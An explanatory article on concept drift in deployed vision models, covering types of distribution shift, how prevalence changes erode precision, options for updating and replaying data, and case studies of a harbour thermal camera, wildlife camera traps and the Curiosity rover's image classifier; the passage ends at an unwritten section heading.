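# Concept drift in deployed vision models and the case for updating them during long missions

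## What drift is and how it makes a vision model less accurate

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the species of an animal, a box around each ship, or the part of the ground that a car can drive on. Most current vision models are neural networks, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by running it on images that come with the correct answers, called labels, and adjusting the weights until its answers mostly match. A model is deployed once people rely on it for images that nobody has labelled. If nobody changes the weights after that, engineers call it a frozen model.

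Vision models are trained on the assumption that later images will resemble earlier ones, which often holds well enough on a short job. During a long mission, such as a camera's years on a harbour wall or a satellite's in orbit, the scenes, the equipment and the users' questions have time to change, and the model is often hard to reach. Drift is any change after training in the images a model receives or in the labels that are correct for them. Some drift is harmless, and some is easy to miss because it ruins one measure of quality without affecting the others.

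In *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) described concepts that "drift", giving the example of a fox that must revise its idea of a rabbit when the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. Their program, STAGGER, learned simple rules from a stream of examples. In *Beyond incremental processing*, a companion paper from the same year, they changed the rule partway through a run, such as from "small or circular" to "blue or green". Performance fell straight after each change, and the program then learned the new rule. They also noted that when a prediction fails, the learner has to decide whether the failure is noise or the start of a change, which is still difficult.

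Ten years later, Widmer and Kubat (1996) explained many such changes in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. The right answer may depend on a hidden context, a condition that the learner cannot observe. "Mild weather" means different temperatures in Siberia and Central Africa, and a program that receives only the thermometer reading cannot tell which meaning applies. Widmer and Kubat's programs relied only on a window of recent examples. One version cut the window by a fifth when it detected signs of drift, and another stored old rules in case an earlier context returned. By the time Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2014) published *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, the work had spread across so many fields that researchers were inventing the same methods under different names.

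### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write X for an image and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(X,Y) describes how often each pairing of image and label turns up. Gama and colleagues say that drift has occurred between two times, t0 and t1, if the joint distribution at t0 differs from the one at t1. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into parts:

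p(X,Y) = p(X) · p(Y|X) = p(Y) · p(X|Y)

Here p(X) is the distribution of images, p(Y|X) gives the correct label for a given image, p(Y) is how common each class is, and p(X|Y) describes what members of a class look like. The kinds of drift differ in which of these distributions changes.

In covariate shift, p(X) changes but p(Y|X) does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a model that developers trained on daytime images and then used at night. A lorry is still a lorry in the dark, so the correct label does not change. The model still gets worse because it only approximates p(Y|X), and the approximation is good where training images were plentiful. It had few or no night images to learn from, so it has to extrapolate at night.

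In label shift, p(Y) changes but p(X|Y) does not. For example, a wildlife camera records many deer in autumn and few in spring, though the deer look the same. Label shift can also occur when a model is moved to another place. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a collection of first-person video for testing models in unfamiliar conditions, includes a test in which the model trains on footage from every location but one, and the classes occur in different proportions at the location left out.

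In concept shift, p(Y|X) changes, so the same image now has a different correct label. For example, if a port authority decides that jet skis, which its model had learned to ignore, now count as vessels, the correct label for every past image of a jet ski changes even though the images stay the same. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates covariate shift by blurring images, adding noise, or changing colours and backgrounds while keeping the labels, and simulates concept shift by keeping the images and reassigning the labels among the classes.

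The type of shift determines what can help. Under covariate and label shift, some part of the old relationship between images and labels survives, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists several standard techniques that can often correct part of the damage. Under concept shift, the relationship the model learned is itself out of date. Concept shift is also harder to detect, because finding a change in p(Y|X) typically takes labelled data, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). If the images look exactly as they did before, inspecting them cannot reveal that their correct labels have changed.

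Real cases do not always fit one category. A deer and a bush might be equally likely to appear as the same dim shape at dusk. If deer and bushes are equally common, the chance that the shape is a deer is one in two. If deer make up only one in twenty of the things in front of the camera, the chance is one in twenty. Label shift therefore changes p(Y|X) for ambiguous images just by changing how common each class is. Concept shift is the better name for cases where the meaning of the label has also changed.

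Papers use different terms for the appearance of an entirely new kind of object. Hodge and colleagues define label shift by the usual formula but illustrate it with a new class appearing. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this event "semantic shift", and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) puts new categories under concept shift. A classifier with a fixed list of answers must pick from that list, so it gets every member of the new class wrong until someone adds the class and retrains it.

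"Concept drift" in the broad sense means any change in p(X,Y), and in the narrow sense it means concept shift alone. Gama and colleagues formally define the term in the broad sense, but their survey deals mainly with the narrow one, which they call "real concept drift". *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) collects seven names for a change in p(Y|X). One of them is "population drift", which Gama and colleagues illustrate with an example much closer to covariate shift, in which a news site gets a new editor and the writing style changes but the reader's interests stay the same. Because studies use these terms differently, anyone comparing them has to check which distribution changed in each study.

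### Causes and time patterns

Changes in light and season are the most familiar causes of drift. Snow covers the ground, leaves fall, the sun sits lower, and fog or rain may be heavier than the designers planned for. A moving platform also changes location and viewpoint. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ, and a camera whose changed angle shows objects in orientations missing from the training data.

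The sensor also changes. Lenses blur, and worn mountings let the camera vibrate. A replacement camera may render colours or heat differently from the one that took the training images. Robot engineers also use "drift" for changes in the robot itself. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses "long-horizon drift" for the slow decay of a robot's position estimates, sensor calibration and clocks over a long deployment. This decay causes covariate shift once it alters the images that reach the model.

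People cause the remaining changes. They bring new kinds of vehicles or equipment into the scene, revise the categories they want reported, and sometimes try to defeat the model. The best-documented opponents are spammers, who rewrite their messages to get past filters. People use camouflage netting, fresh paint and decoys in a similar way against cameras. Unlike the weather, an opponent who learns what the model misses will do more of it.

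The timing of drift matters as much as its cause. Gama and colleagues illustrate sudden drift with a plant that replaces a sensor with one of different calibration, and slow drift with a sensor that wears out and becomes less accurate. Many authors distinguish two kinds of slow drift. In gradual drift, old and new conditions alternate, with the new ones becoming more frequent, like snowy days in early winter. In incremental drift, conditions change in many small steps, like dirt building up on a lens. In recurring drift, past conditions return, as night and the seasons do for outdoor cameras. A bird that sits on the camera for a minute is an outlier rather than drift, and a model that adapted to it would get worse.

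Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had to handle both gradual and sudden drift. Its vision software used colour to judge which ground ahead was drivable, but the colour of drivable ground changed with the surface, the light, and dust or dirt on the camera. The software represented drivable colours as a set of bell-shaped clusters. When the light changed slowly, it adjusted the existing clusters. When the car left a paved road for an unpaved one, it replaced old clusters with new ones. If it had adapted at a single speed, it would have been either too slow to follow a change of surface or too unstable under slowly changing light.

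### How an unchanged model loses precision

Label shift is the simplest way to show that a model can fail even when neither the model nor the appearance of its targets changes. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the images that contain a target and 5% of the images that do not. On 2,000 images, half of them with targets, it correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 50. Its precision, the share of flagged images that contain a target, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.

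If targets become scarce, so that only 100 of the 2,000 images contain one, the detector flags 95 of those and 5% of the remaining 1,900, which is another 95. Precision drops to 50%. With 20 targets in 2,000 images, there would be 19 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of 16%. The person answering the alarms would soon stop trusting them, but a supervisor who watched only overall accuracy would notice no change, because the detector judges 95% of all images correctly in every case.

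In general, if π is the share of images with a target (the prevalence), s the share of targets that the detector finds and f the share of other images that it wrongly flags, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Once targets are rare, halving their number roughly halves the precision.

The formula holds up well in practice. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a single detector reached precisions of 100% and 91% on two data sets where nearly everything was a target. On a third set, where the prevalence was 10.5%, the formula gave a precision of 17.7% and the measured precision was 18.3%. The average of the first two precisions would have suggested 95.5%. The data sets are named after US economic announcements rather than anything visual, and the detector was poor, with a false-alarm rate of 36%, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

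*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real medical images. It describes a contest to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that doctors monitor because it occasionally turns malignant. The public training set had 158 diseased images among 3,095, or about 5%. The organisers scored the entries at one diseased image per hundred normal ones, and precision was low for most of the 11 teams, even when a model separated the two classes well overall.

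One entry shows covariate shift and label shift together. A team from the University of Tokyo measured its model by AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. AUROC averaged 0.95 on held-out parts of the training data and fell to 0.77 on the organisers' development set. Class frequencies do not affect AUROC, so label shift cannot explain the fall. The team attributed it to differences in imaging conditions and between hospitals, which is covariate shift. With the threshold low enough to catch 90% of the diseased images, precision was 1.1%, compared with about 1% if the model had flagged every image.

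Label shift also makes the scores behind a model's decisions unreliable. Most classifiers give each image a score between 0 and 1 and raise an alarm above some threshold. If a model is well calibrated, images that score 0.7 contain a target seven times in ten. But calibration depends on the class frequencies. An image with a 0.7 chance of containing a target when half of all images do has only a 0.11 chance when one in twenty does. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this on 30 medical image tasks by varying only the mix of classes in the images given to trained networks. Calibration worsened as the mix moved away from the original, and thresholds tuned on the original mix did not carry over. Accuracy differed from its value in development by as much as 18 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines precision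 with the share of targets found, differed by up to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 53 research papers that had used the same data, only one mentioned adjusting the calibration.

### The choices in an update

Anyone who wants to counter drift has to decide what to change in the model, where the new labels will come from and when to make the change.

The smallest change is to adjust the threshold or the step that converts raw scores into confidences. One team in the Barrett's contest added such a step to a network of 23.5 million weights using only two extra numbers. This kind of adjustment suits label shift, where the model still ranks images sensibly but its probabilities are wrong. It cannot help if targets and background now receive the same scores.

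The next option is to retrain only the last layer. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of features, such as edges, textures and shapes, and the last layer weighs these features to reach an answer. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, a last layer that chooses between two answers has about 4,000 weights, so retraining it needs few labelled images and produces a very small file to send to a remote device. This can work if the old features still tell the classes apart. In principle, it can also handle concept shift like the jet-ski example, where the features are still useful but the correct answers for them have changed.

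If the features themselves fail, as they may when a new sensor makes everything look different, the developers have to retrain all the weights. That takes more labelled data and more computing, and they have to send the whole model to wherever it runs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small amount of new data, whether that changes all the weights or only the last layer. In the Barrett's contest, one team trained only the final classification layers, and another trained the last part of the network first and then the whole network. The entries differed in so many other ways that their scores don't show which option works best.

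Getting labels is usually the harder problem. In the standard procedure in Gama and colleagues, the model makes a prediction, receives the true answer, and then updates. A camera in the field may receive the true answer late or never. The survey points out that if correct answers were easy to get, there would be little need for the model. Paying people to label a sample of new images is the most reliable solution, but also the slowest.

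The alternative is a weak label, which is inferred from an indirect source without anyone looking at the image. Researchers studying the mood of Twitter messages have used the writers' own smileys as labels. Stanley's software labelled terrain automatically using laser measurements of the ground nearby. Developers can also run a teacher model, a larger and more accurate network whose outputs serve as training labels for the small model on the device. Weak labels are cheap and quick to produce, but their errors carry over to the updated model. Test-time adaptation uses no labels and adjusts the model on the unlabelled images it processes in use.

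Developers can update a model at fixed intervals, when a trigger suggests that drift has occurred, or continuously. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* (2019) recommends continuous updating for gradual and recurring drift, which is harder to handle with methods that wait to detect drift. Updates at fixed intervals are easy to plan, but they waste effort when nothing has changed and come late when conditions change suddenly. A trigger saves that effort only if it fires at the right moments, and one that monitors only the images will miss pure concept shift. Continuous updating leaves the least time to check each new version before deployment.

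The update interval is the time from one update to the next. The update delay is the time from collecting new data to running a model trained on it, including labelling, training, testing and transmission. With a four-week interval and a two-week delay, the newest data behind the model in use is always between two and six weeks old. If conditions last only a few weeks, a model trained for snow can arrive just as the thaw begins. Shortening the interval does not solve this, because even a newly updated model would be trained on data at least two weeks old.

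### Forgetting and replay

Updating a model can cause forgetting, a loss of accuracy on conditions it learned earlier. A neural network uses the same weights for every condition, so training only on winter images adjusts those weights to reduce winter errors, and nothing protects the model's accuracy in summer. Forgetting can go unnoticed for months because the model does well on the winter images arriving at the time. To catch it, developers need to keep labelled images from the old conditions and test each new version on them before release.

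In the older literature, "forgetting" has a different meaning. Widmer and Kubat use it for a learner deliberately dropping old examples from its window so that they stop influencing the current rule. A short window lets the model adapt quickly after a change but makes it unstable when conditions are stable, while a long window makes it steadier but slower to react. Instead of dropping examples at a fixed age, a developer can give them less weight as they get older. Both methods assume that recent data is the most relevant, and Gama and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when old conditions return.

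The usual remedy for unwanted forgetting in networks is replay. Developers store some of the old labelled images and mix them into each round of training so that the network stays accurate on both old and new images. Storage on a remote device is limited, and reservoir sampling, a technique from the same survey, is one way to choose which images to keep. A device with room for 10,000 images keeps the first 10,000. After that, it keeps image number i with probability 10,000/i and deletes a randomly chosen stored image to make room. After a million images, each one has a 1% chance of being in the store, regardless of when it arrived. However, conditions that are rare in the stream will also be rare in the store. If one image in a thousand showed fog, the store will hold about ten foggy images, so a developer who cares about fog has to reserve space for it.

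Whether replaying old images helps depends on the kind of drift. After covariate shift, the old images still have correct labels, and they become useful again when the old conditions return. After label shift, the labels are still correct, but the images may reproduce class frequencies that no longer apply, so the threshold should be rechecked. After concept shift, some of the stored labels are wrong. For example, if a port authority replayed last year's images without relabelling the jet skis, it would train its model to keep ignoring them.

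## Fixed cameras through the seasons: a harbour's thermal camera and wildlife cameras

A fixed camera gives the cleanest measurement of drift, because nearly all the changes in its images come from the weather, the season and passers-by. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) published 298 hours of footage from one such camera overlooking the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They cut the recordings into two-minute clips, one every half hour, and attached weather readings from the Danish Meteorological Institute.

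The thermal camera converts heat into shades of grey, and no shade stands for a fixed temperature. On a winter night a person is far warmer than the quay, but in summer the quay warms up, and the relative brightness of people and background can even reverse. The correct label for a person does not change, so this is covariate shift.

The footage covers May to September 2020 and January to May 2021, although the same paper also describes it as running from January to August. By the recording dates, the August images are about six months older than the February ones. The tests below therefore measure how much the difference between two seasons affects a model, and cannot show the effects of a camera's slow wear over several years.

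### The harbour: what a model trained in February loses

Nikolov and colleagues trained two widely used detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to draw boxes around people. They used 100 labelled frames from February, the coldest month, for training and another 100 from each of January, April and August for testing. They scored the detectors with mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more people and draws fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

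| Detector | Training frames | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 100 from February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 from February, 100 from March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 from February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 from February, 100 from March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

Between January and April, YOLOv5 lost 39% of its score and Faster R-CNN lost 60%. Spreading the 100 training frames over all of February did not help. YOLOv5 scored 0.539 in April when trained on frames from the single coldest day, and 0.486 when trained on frames from the full month. More varied training data helped only the other networks in the study, which each learned from 5,000 unlabelled frames, although Nikolov and colleagues conclude that it improved every model.

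Most of those other networks were autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and do so badly when the image is unfamiliar. For the simplest one, the rebuilding error had a correlation of 0.68 with temperature, 0.64 with humidity and 0.55 with the change between day and night. Rain and wind direction had almost no effect. The link was much weaker for the detectors. YOLOv5's score had a correlation of 0.26 with temperature, which would account for only about 7% of the variation from frame to frame. Temperature also doesn't explain the poor results in April. That month averaged 4.5 °C, five degrees warmer than February, and YOLOv5 did equally badly in August, which averaged 17 °C.

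The second row for each detector comes from a trial update. The team fed the simple autoencoder's error, along with temperature, humidity and whether it was day or night, to two outlier-detection programs fitted to February data. They chose 5 March based on the first run of seven days with many outliers. They then labelled 100 frames from the following week, added them to the February frames and retrained.

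Every score rose, and the gain in April was large. Part of it probably came from having twice as many labelled frames, since the January scores rose too, even though January already looked like February. The comparison has no run with 200 February frames, which would have separated the effect of more data from that of newer data. The team also didn't try updating on any other date, so the trial shows that new data helped but not that the trigger fired at a good time. After the update, YOLOv5 was still 0.26 worse in August than in January.

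### Later versions of the harbour data

The Aalborg data have since been used in a series of contests. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, held in 2022, for which the labels were extended to 1,689 clips from 188 days, with boxes for people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Entrants trained models on one February day, one February week or the whole month. Scores were averaged over ten levels of required overlap, which is stricter than mAP50, and months further from February counted for more.

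The organisers' YOLOv5 baseline scored 0.087 when trained on a day, 0.159 on a week and 0.196 on a month. The winning team scored 0.280, 0.324 and 0.338. Better engineering therefore raised scores more than extra February data did, and extending the training data from a week to a month added little. The runners-up trained on a single week even when the rules allowed the month, because the rest of February had not improved their results. Johansen and colleagues took this to mean that the variety of the training images matters more than their number.

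The winner's month-trained model still drifted, scoring 0.414 in January, 0.257 in July and 0.478 in September, its best month. Distance in time from February cannot explain the September score. Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model the organisers examined. It rose with humidity, so April's damp air is not an obvious cause of the 2021 losses either.

Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues (2025) released the current version, *LTDv2*, with temperature, humidity and solar radiation readings for each clip. Fourteen teams submitted final entries to a contest on it, and *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) still reports failures that depended on the month. In *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, Zaben and Islam (2026) trained a newer YOLO model with random brightness changes, to imitate seasonal change and an ageing sensor, and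 switched off colour changes, which make no sense in a grey image. The model beat the official baseline by 4.4%, but its mAP50 still fell by 28%, from 0.610 in February to 0.438 in April.

Another 2026 approach uses one frozen model to handle varied conditions. In *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026) trained a detector with several specialised parts and a router that chooses among them based on the image's appearance. For each image, the router switches on the fewest parts whose combined probability passes a threshold. On LTDv2, the detector had the highest peak accuracy and the most consistent ranking from month to month. This design can reduce the number of updates, but the parts can only specialise in conditions present in the training images.

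### A new place is a different problem from a new season

Wildlife researchers have far more fixed cameras than harbour authorities do. Their camera traps stand in forests and on savannahs and photograph passing animals. Most computer-vision work on these images has tested whether a model trained on images from some cameras works on images from others. The iWildCam contests split their images by camera location, so no camera in the training set appears in the test set. Their data are also part of WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts.

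Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, argue that ecologists mostly need to know whether a model will stay reliable at one site. At a new site, the background, vegetation and species all differ at once, and nobody has labelled any local images yet. At an existing site, much of the scene persists, past conditions return, and the operator can collect labels. Training on more places can improve a model's performance in new ones, but that improvement gives little information about how the model will fare at one waterhole in its second dry season. An iWildCam score should therefore not be read as a measure of drift over time.

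Jeon and colleagues assembled StreamTrap from 17 public collections to measure change at single sites. It covers 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 images spanning at least six months. They split each camera's images into 30-day intervals, merging any interval with fewer than 200 images into its neighbour. At each step, a model trains on all labelled images up to the present interval and is tested on the next one. The score is the average of the accuracies for each species, so a model cannot do well by recognising only the most common animal.

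Their frozen model was BioCLIP 2, a large network trained on images from across biology, which can name more than 800,000 species. They gave it the list of species known at each site but no local training. It averaged 84.3% over all cameras, scoring above 90% at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

### Did updating beat the frozen model?

Ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results than leaving the model frozen at all 20 cameras tested, which were chosen to span easy and hard sites. The frozen model averaged 75.8%, while a model fine-tuned at each interval on everything collected so far averaged 53.2%. At one camera, the frozen model scored 66.0% and the fine-tuned model scored 11.4%.

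Jeon and colleagues found two causes. The first is that some species appear far more often than others. The two most common species make up about 71% of a typical camera's images, roughly 4,500 pictures, while the two rarest have about 49 between them. Training on such a set biases the network towards the common animals. The second is that the mix of species changes quickly, which is label shift. The team measured it by summing the absolute changes in each species' share of the images from one interval to the next, then averaging over the intervals. One camera scored 0.77, meaning that on average about 39% of the images shifted from some species to others at each step. A steadier camera scored 0.12, or about 6%.

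Two changes to the training fixed much of this. The first was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains small extra matrices beside them. The second was a training penalty called balanced softmax:

loss = −log( n_y · exp(η_y) / Σ_c n_c · exp(η_c) )

Here y is the correct species, η_c is the network's raw score for species c, and n_c is the number of training images of that species. Suppose a camera has 900 deer images and 10 fox images. If the network gives a fox picture equal raw scores for both species, the counts raise the probability of deer to 99%. The penalty is therefore large, and training raises the fox score. In use, the counts are left out and the raw scores are compared directly.

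Neither LoRA nor balanced softmax helped much alone. In a test that pooled all of a site's training data, ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.9%, LoRA 86.0%, balanced softmax 85.1%, and the two together 90.3%. In the month-by-month test on the 20 cameras, the combination averaged 82.2%, against 75.8% for the frozen model. It was less accurate than the frozen model at five cameras, four of which were among the six where the frozen model had been most accurate. The largest gain, from 55.8% to 82.6%, came at the camera where the frozen model had been least accurate. Where a frozen model is already about 90% accurate, updating can add little and may reduce accuracy.

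The frozen model also had a list of local species to choose from, which many sites cannot provide. When Jeon and colleagues removed this list at ten cameras and made the models choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark, the frozen model fell from 82.5% to 37.8%, while the updated one fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. A correct list of local species provides much of the benefit of an update and takes far less work than labelling images.

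### Rare species and late labels

The main StreamTrap scores leave out any species with fewer than ten images in an interval. When Jeon and colleagues put those species back into the test at the same ten cameras, the updated model scored 73.4%, barely above the frozen model's 73.1%. A model trained on all the site's data from every interval, which had led with 88.3%, dropped to 66.8%, below the frozen one. They suspect that heavy training on common animals makes the network forget what it had originally learned about rare ones. Ten cameras is a small sample, but rare animals are often the ones ecologists most want to find, and an average over common species would hide this loss of accuracy.

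One partial remedy adds a constant to the scores of species that are scarce or missing in the recent data. Another averages the weights of the updated model with those of the original. On a further 50 cameras, the updated model scored 79.8% on its own, 83.7% with the first remedy and 83.2% with the second. The two higher scores are best cases, because the team tuned both remedies with knowledge of the future test images.

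It was hard to predict whether updating at a given interval would help. Jeon and colleagues collected decisions from 80 cameras, half from intervals where updating later proved right and half from intervals where it proved wrong. Where updating was right, the updated model scored 89.6% and the old one 64.6%. Where it was wrong, the updated model scored 65.3% and the old one 86.2%. A bad update therefore lowered the score about as much as a missed one. The team tried two triggers that need no labels, one based on the model's confidence and one on how far new images lay from old ones. Both chose correctly 47% to 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Because the team chose the even split, the figures don't measure how often an update helps in the field.

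The same numbers give a rough estimate of the effect of late labels. StreamTrap assumes that people finish labelling each interval before the next begins, which few field projects manage. If the labels come one interval late, the camera runs a model trained without the newest month, which is the "old" model in this experiment. The delay would lower the score by 25 percentage points in the intervals where the newest month added useful training data, but in the others the older model would do better.

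### When last winter is a better guide than last month

An older model can outperform a newer one because outdoor drift recurs with the seasons. On 1 December, a camera in a northern forest is about to record snow, bare trees and long nights. Its November images mostly show wet leaves, and the labelled images most like the coming weeks are from the previous December.

Jeon and colleagues tested how much choosing among old versions of a model could help. For each coming interval, they picked whichever version already trained at that site did best on the interval's test images. On the 50 cameras, this raised the average from 79.8% to 86.1%, close to the 87.0% of a model trained on data from every interval, past and future. This method can't be used in practice because it needs labels from the future, and picking the highest of many scores inflates the result. StreamTrap also includes cameras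 with only six months of images, too short for a season to return, so some of the gain may come from avoiding a bad update. Even so, the newest model was often not the best one to run.

Because seasons repeat, old images remain useful. A three-month window, which would suit drift in one direction, drops December's images in March and leaves the model with only autumn images at the start of the next winter. A twelve-month window always includes the coming month from the previous year. Two years or more is safer, since a single mild winter provides hardly any images of snow. Ecologists archive their labelled images anyway and train on ordinary computers away from the camera, so they seldom have a reason to delete any. The StreamTrap models were trained on the whole archive at every step, which is replay without a storage limit.

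A busy summer can produce many times more images than a quiet winter, so a developer who keeps all the data can draw equal numbers from each month. Old model versions are worth keeping too. With LoRA, each version is a small set of extra matrices, so a project could store one for every month. In the first days of snow, the team could label a few dozen images to check whether last winter's version does better than the current one.

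### Does a full year of training data remove the need for updates?

If the seasons repeat, a model trained on one complete year should have seen the full range of conditions and could then be frozen. Some evidence supports this. For eight cameras that ran for more than a year, Jeon and colleagues stopped the updates at different points and scored the frozen model on the remaining intervals. With no site training, the model scored 76.2%. Training on the first quarter of the intervals, about one season in a deployment of little over a year, lowered the score to 73.1%. The score rose to 77.8% after half the intervals and 82.7% after three quarters. However, the later scores rest on fewer and different test months, and eight cameras are too few to settle the question.

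Models trained on a site's data from every interval give an upper limit on what training on a full year of data could achieve. On the 20 cameras they averaged 90.4%, about eight points above the models updated month by month. But they had trained on images from the same weeks as the test, and a model trained last year has no images from this year. The training method also mattered. Across all 546 cameras, ordinary fine-tuning on the complete data did worse than the frozen BioCLIP 2 at 214, while fine-tuning with LoRA and balanced softmax did worse at 72. At the six worst of these 72, the training and test images differed sharply even though they came from the same camera and period. For example, one set had mostly daytime pictures and the other mostly night pictures.

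The harbour data are not enough to settle the question, because the labelled footage has no images from October to December and covers no season twice. Johansen and colleagues doubted that complete coverage was feasible, estimating that it could take years' worth of labelled data. They also pointed out that people change what they wear, as when the pandemic brought in masks. At wildlife sites, a second year is similar to the first but not identical, because vegetation grows, animals migrate, and a species may appear that was not recorded in the first year.

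A full year of images is therefore a good reason to update less often, but the evidence does not support stopping altogether. The camera also needs a model during the year it takes to collect those images, and a careless update does the most harm in the early months, when the site has the least data of its own. For many wildlife cameras, it is better to start with the large pretrained model and a local species list, label images from each season, and switch to a site-trained model once it beats the pretrained one on labelled images from several different months, including images of rare species.

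## The Curiosity rover's image classifier

Unlike a fixed camera, which sees the same scene every year, a rover drives on and may never photograph the same ground again. NASA's Curiosity rover has been driving across Mars since August 2012. Its images go to the Planetary Data System (PDS), NASA's public archive of mission data, which can be searched on a website called the PDS Image Atlas. Since late 2016, a neural network named MSLNet, after Curiosity's mission, the Mars Science Laboratory, has tagged the images by content, so an engineer can search for every picture of a wheel. *Mars Image Content Classification* (Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's first years of use and a second version of it.

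MSLNet runs on the archive's computers on Earth, not on the rover, so its developers can install a new version without using the low-bandwidth radio links that make it hard to update a model in space. They can also run a new version over old images and replace the tags, whereas nobody can take back a false alarm from a harbour camera. Reruns are quick. HiRISENet, a sister network that classifies images taken from Mars orbit, processed its whole archive in about five days.

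Labels are scarce. *Machine Learning Analysis of PDS Mars Images to Improve Discoverability* (Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the archive held about 12 million images from Curiosity by November 2019. For version 2 of MSLNet, the team labelled 2,900 images. Three trained volunteers looked at each one, and an expert review settled their disagreements. *Mars-Bench* (Purohit, Gajera and colleagues, 2025), which brings together 20 Mars data sets, reports that good labels in this field sometimes take months or years to produce.

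Labelling effort is also easily wasted on similar images. Lu, Wagstaff and colleagues, in *Improved Content-Based Image Classifiers for the PDS Image Atlas* (2019), investigated why version 1 kept failing on drill holes and found that all 36 drill-hole images in its training set showed the same hole. To choose categories for version 2, the team used an algorithm that puts the most unusual images first and reviewed 1,600 images spanning the whole period. *Content-based Classification of Mars Imagery for the PDS Image Atlas* (2019) adds that they tried several ways of using an algorithm to pick the images most worth labelling, but gives no figure for the labelling work saved.

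### Accuracy by Martian day

The team built MSLNet from AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs taken on Earth, and fine-tuned it on Mars images. They divided the labelled images by sol, or Martian day, to imitate real use, in which a model trained on past images has to classify new ones.

| Set | Sols | Approximate dates | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–948 | August 2012 to April 2015 | 2,000, plus 3,920 rotated or flipped copies | 99.6% |
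| Validation | 949–1920 | April 2015 to December 2017 | 300 | 78.3% |
| Test | 1921–2224 | January to November 2018 | 600 | 74.5% |

The 21-point fall in accuracy from training to validation reflects both drift and overfitting. A large network can nearly memorise 2,000 images, so its accuracy on them overstates how well it would do on new images, even those taken on the same day. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed a third group of images from sols 1 to 948 that the network had not trained on.

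Version 1 shows that overfitting can matter a good deal. It scored 98.7% on its training images and 72.8% on its validation images. When Lu and colleagues froze the first four layers during fine-tuning, the validation score rose to 84.0% while the training score barely changed. The images and dates were the same, so better training alone closed about 10 points of the 26-point gap. The rest of the gap can't all be attributed to drift, because the new network may still have been overfitting.

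The smaller fall in version 2, from validation to test, is free of this problem because the network trained on neither set. Wagstaff and colleagues read it as a gradual decline as the rover reached new places. But 3.8 points is a small difference between samples of this size. Its standard error is

√(0.783 × 0.217 / 300 + 0.745 × 0.255 / 600) ≈ 0.030

or 3.0 points, so the fall is only about 1.3 standard errors. With no real change in accuracy, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five. The data are compatible with anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of nearly 10. A gradual decline is plausible, but these two numbers don't establish it.

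Version 1 offers firmer evidence because its image sets were larger. Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues tested it in *Deep Mars* (2018) on 1,640 images from sols 182 to 564 and 1,305 from sols 565 to 1060. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 66.7%, a drop of about 3.6 standard errors. With the better fine-tuning, it still fell from 84.0% to 76.9%. The standard errors may be too small because they treat every image as independent, and a rover may photograph one target many times.

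Those sets differed in their mix of cameras as well as in time. The hand-lens camera on the rover's arm took 9% of version 1's training images, 83% of its validation images and 56% of its test images. The team tried training a separate network for each camera, which raised validation accuracy from 72.8% to 83.7% but cut test accuracy from 66.7% to 50.2%. Choosing between the two designs by validation accuracy would therefore have selected the one that did far worse on later images.

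*Deep Mars* concludes that a mission which moves into new environments will need periodic labelling and retraining. That is a reasonable inference from a falling score, but the team did not test it directly. Version 2's 74.5% and version 1's 76.9% cannot be compared to test it, because the categories and test images differ. The labelled images could be used to test it by training one network on sols 1 to 948 and another on sols 1 to 1920, then testing both on sols 1921 to 2224. The 2021 paper also does not describe a final round of training on all 2,900 images, which would have given the deployed network 900 newer examples without further labelling.

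### Withholding doubtful answers

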